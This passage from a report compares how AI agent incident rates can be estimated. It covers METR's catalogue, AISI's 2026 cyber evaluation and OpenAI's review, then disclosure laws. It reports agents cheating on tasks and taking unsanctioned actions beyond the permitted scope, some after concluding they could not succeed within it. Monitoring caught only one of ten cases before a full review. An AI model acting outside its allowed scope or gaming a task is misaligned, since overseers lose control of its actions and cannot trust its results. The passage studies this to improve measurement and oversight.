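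The number of published incidents also depends on how much each company discloses. METR drew 24 of its 44 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may have misbehaved more often, but a company that describes its incidents in detail will have more of them on a public list even if its agents behave no worse than others. Companies supplied another two incidents anonymously, much as banks contribute to a loss data consortium.

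The remaining 18 came from METR's own tests. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and included only the most interesting ones. The catalogue is useful for studying what agents do, but dividing 44 by any number of runs would not give a meaningful rate.

### A test with a known denominator

AISI's July 2026 evaluation avoids one of these problems because AISI knows how many runs there were. AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. That is a rate of 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent.

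The runs were not fully independent, since some agents used what others had left behind, so the true uncertainty is wider. The average also depends on the mix of models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been more than twice as high. The count of events also depends on how actions are grouped. AISI catalogued 19 actions in the ten runs, but says they formed a few connected behaviors, most of them from one sustained line of activity by one agent. A bank applying the Basel rule on common root causes would probably record them as fewer than ten events.

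The investigation also shows how much a full review can change the count. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and AISI staff quickly traced it to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in nine more. Without the full review, AISI would have recorded only one of the ten cases. The review may have missed others, so ten is best treated as a minimum. AISI is also auditing earlier evaluations for behavior that nobody noticed at the time.

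The rate cannot be applied to ordinary use because the test conditions probably raised it. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. However, some agents acted outside the scope even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behavior is in other settings.

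OpenAI's retrospective review has the opposite weakness. Information Age reports that it covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even with only one billion runs, the 19 published incidents would be a rate of about one in 53 million, compared with one in 12 at AISI. Differences between the models alone can't explain such a large gap. Most of OpenAI's runs may have offered little opportunity for harm, a single published incident can cover many runs, and nobody outside the company knows how many incidents the review missed or left unpublished. Neither figure is a usable estimate for an agent working in a bank.

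### Duties to report

Some laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but they mostly cover severe harm, and the reports go to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026. They have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The Australian portal incident probably falls outside this definition, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

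The European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025. The Act's definition covers death and serious damage to health, property or the environment, along with serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. Providers would not have to report an unauthorized act as a serious incident if it caused none of these, just as a profitable breach leaves no entry in a bank's loss database.

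Publication is still largely voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would publish cases within six business days if they are ready to disclose and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that affect other organizations, take longer. The incidents that outsiders most need to know about therefore have the loosest deadline, and incidents that the company has not found go unpublished whatever the deadline.

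Australia is considering a mandatory scheme for AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome one. Anthropic also said it would already notify the Australian authorities within days if it detected such an incident.

How much such a scheme would help estimate rates depends on its design. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify seven features on which reporting systems differ, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether the system covers near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A system that covers near-misses would record the AI equivalent of Leeson's recovered account. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need the number of runs or tasks that could have produced an incident.

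A new duty to publish incidents would also make the record harder to compare over time. Suppose companies detect 60 percent of their incidents, and the duty raises the share of those they publish from 30 to 90 percent. The public record would then cover 54 percent of all incidents, up from 18 percent. Published incidents would triple in the first year even if the agents behaved exactly as before, and 46 percent of incidents would still be missing.
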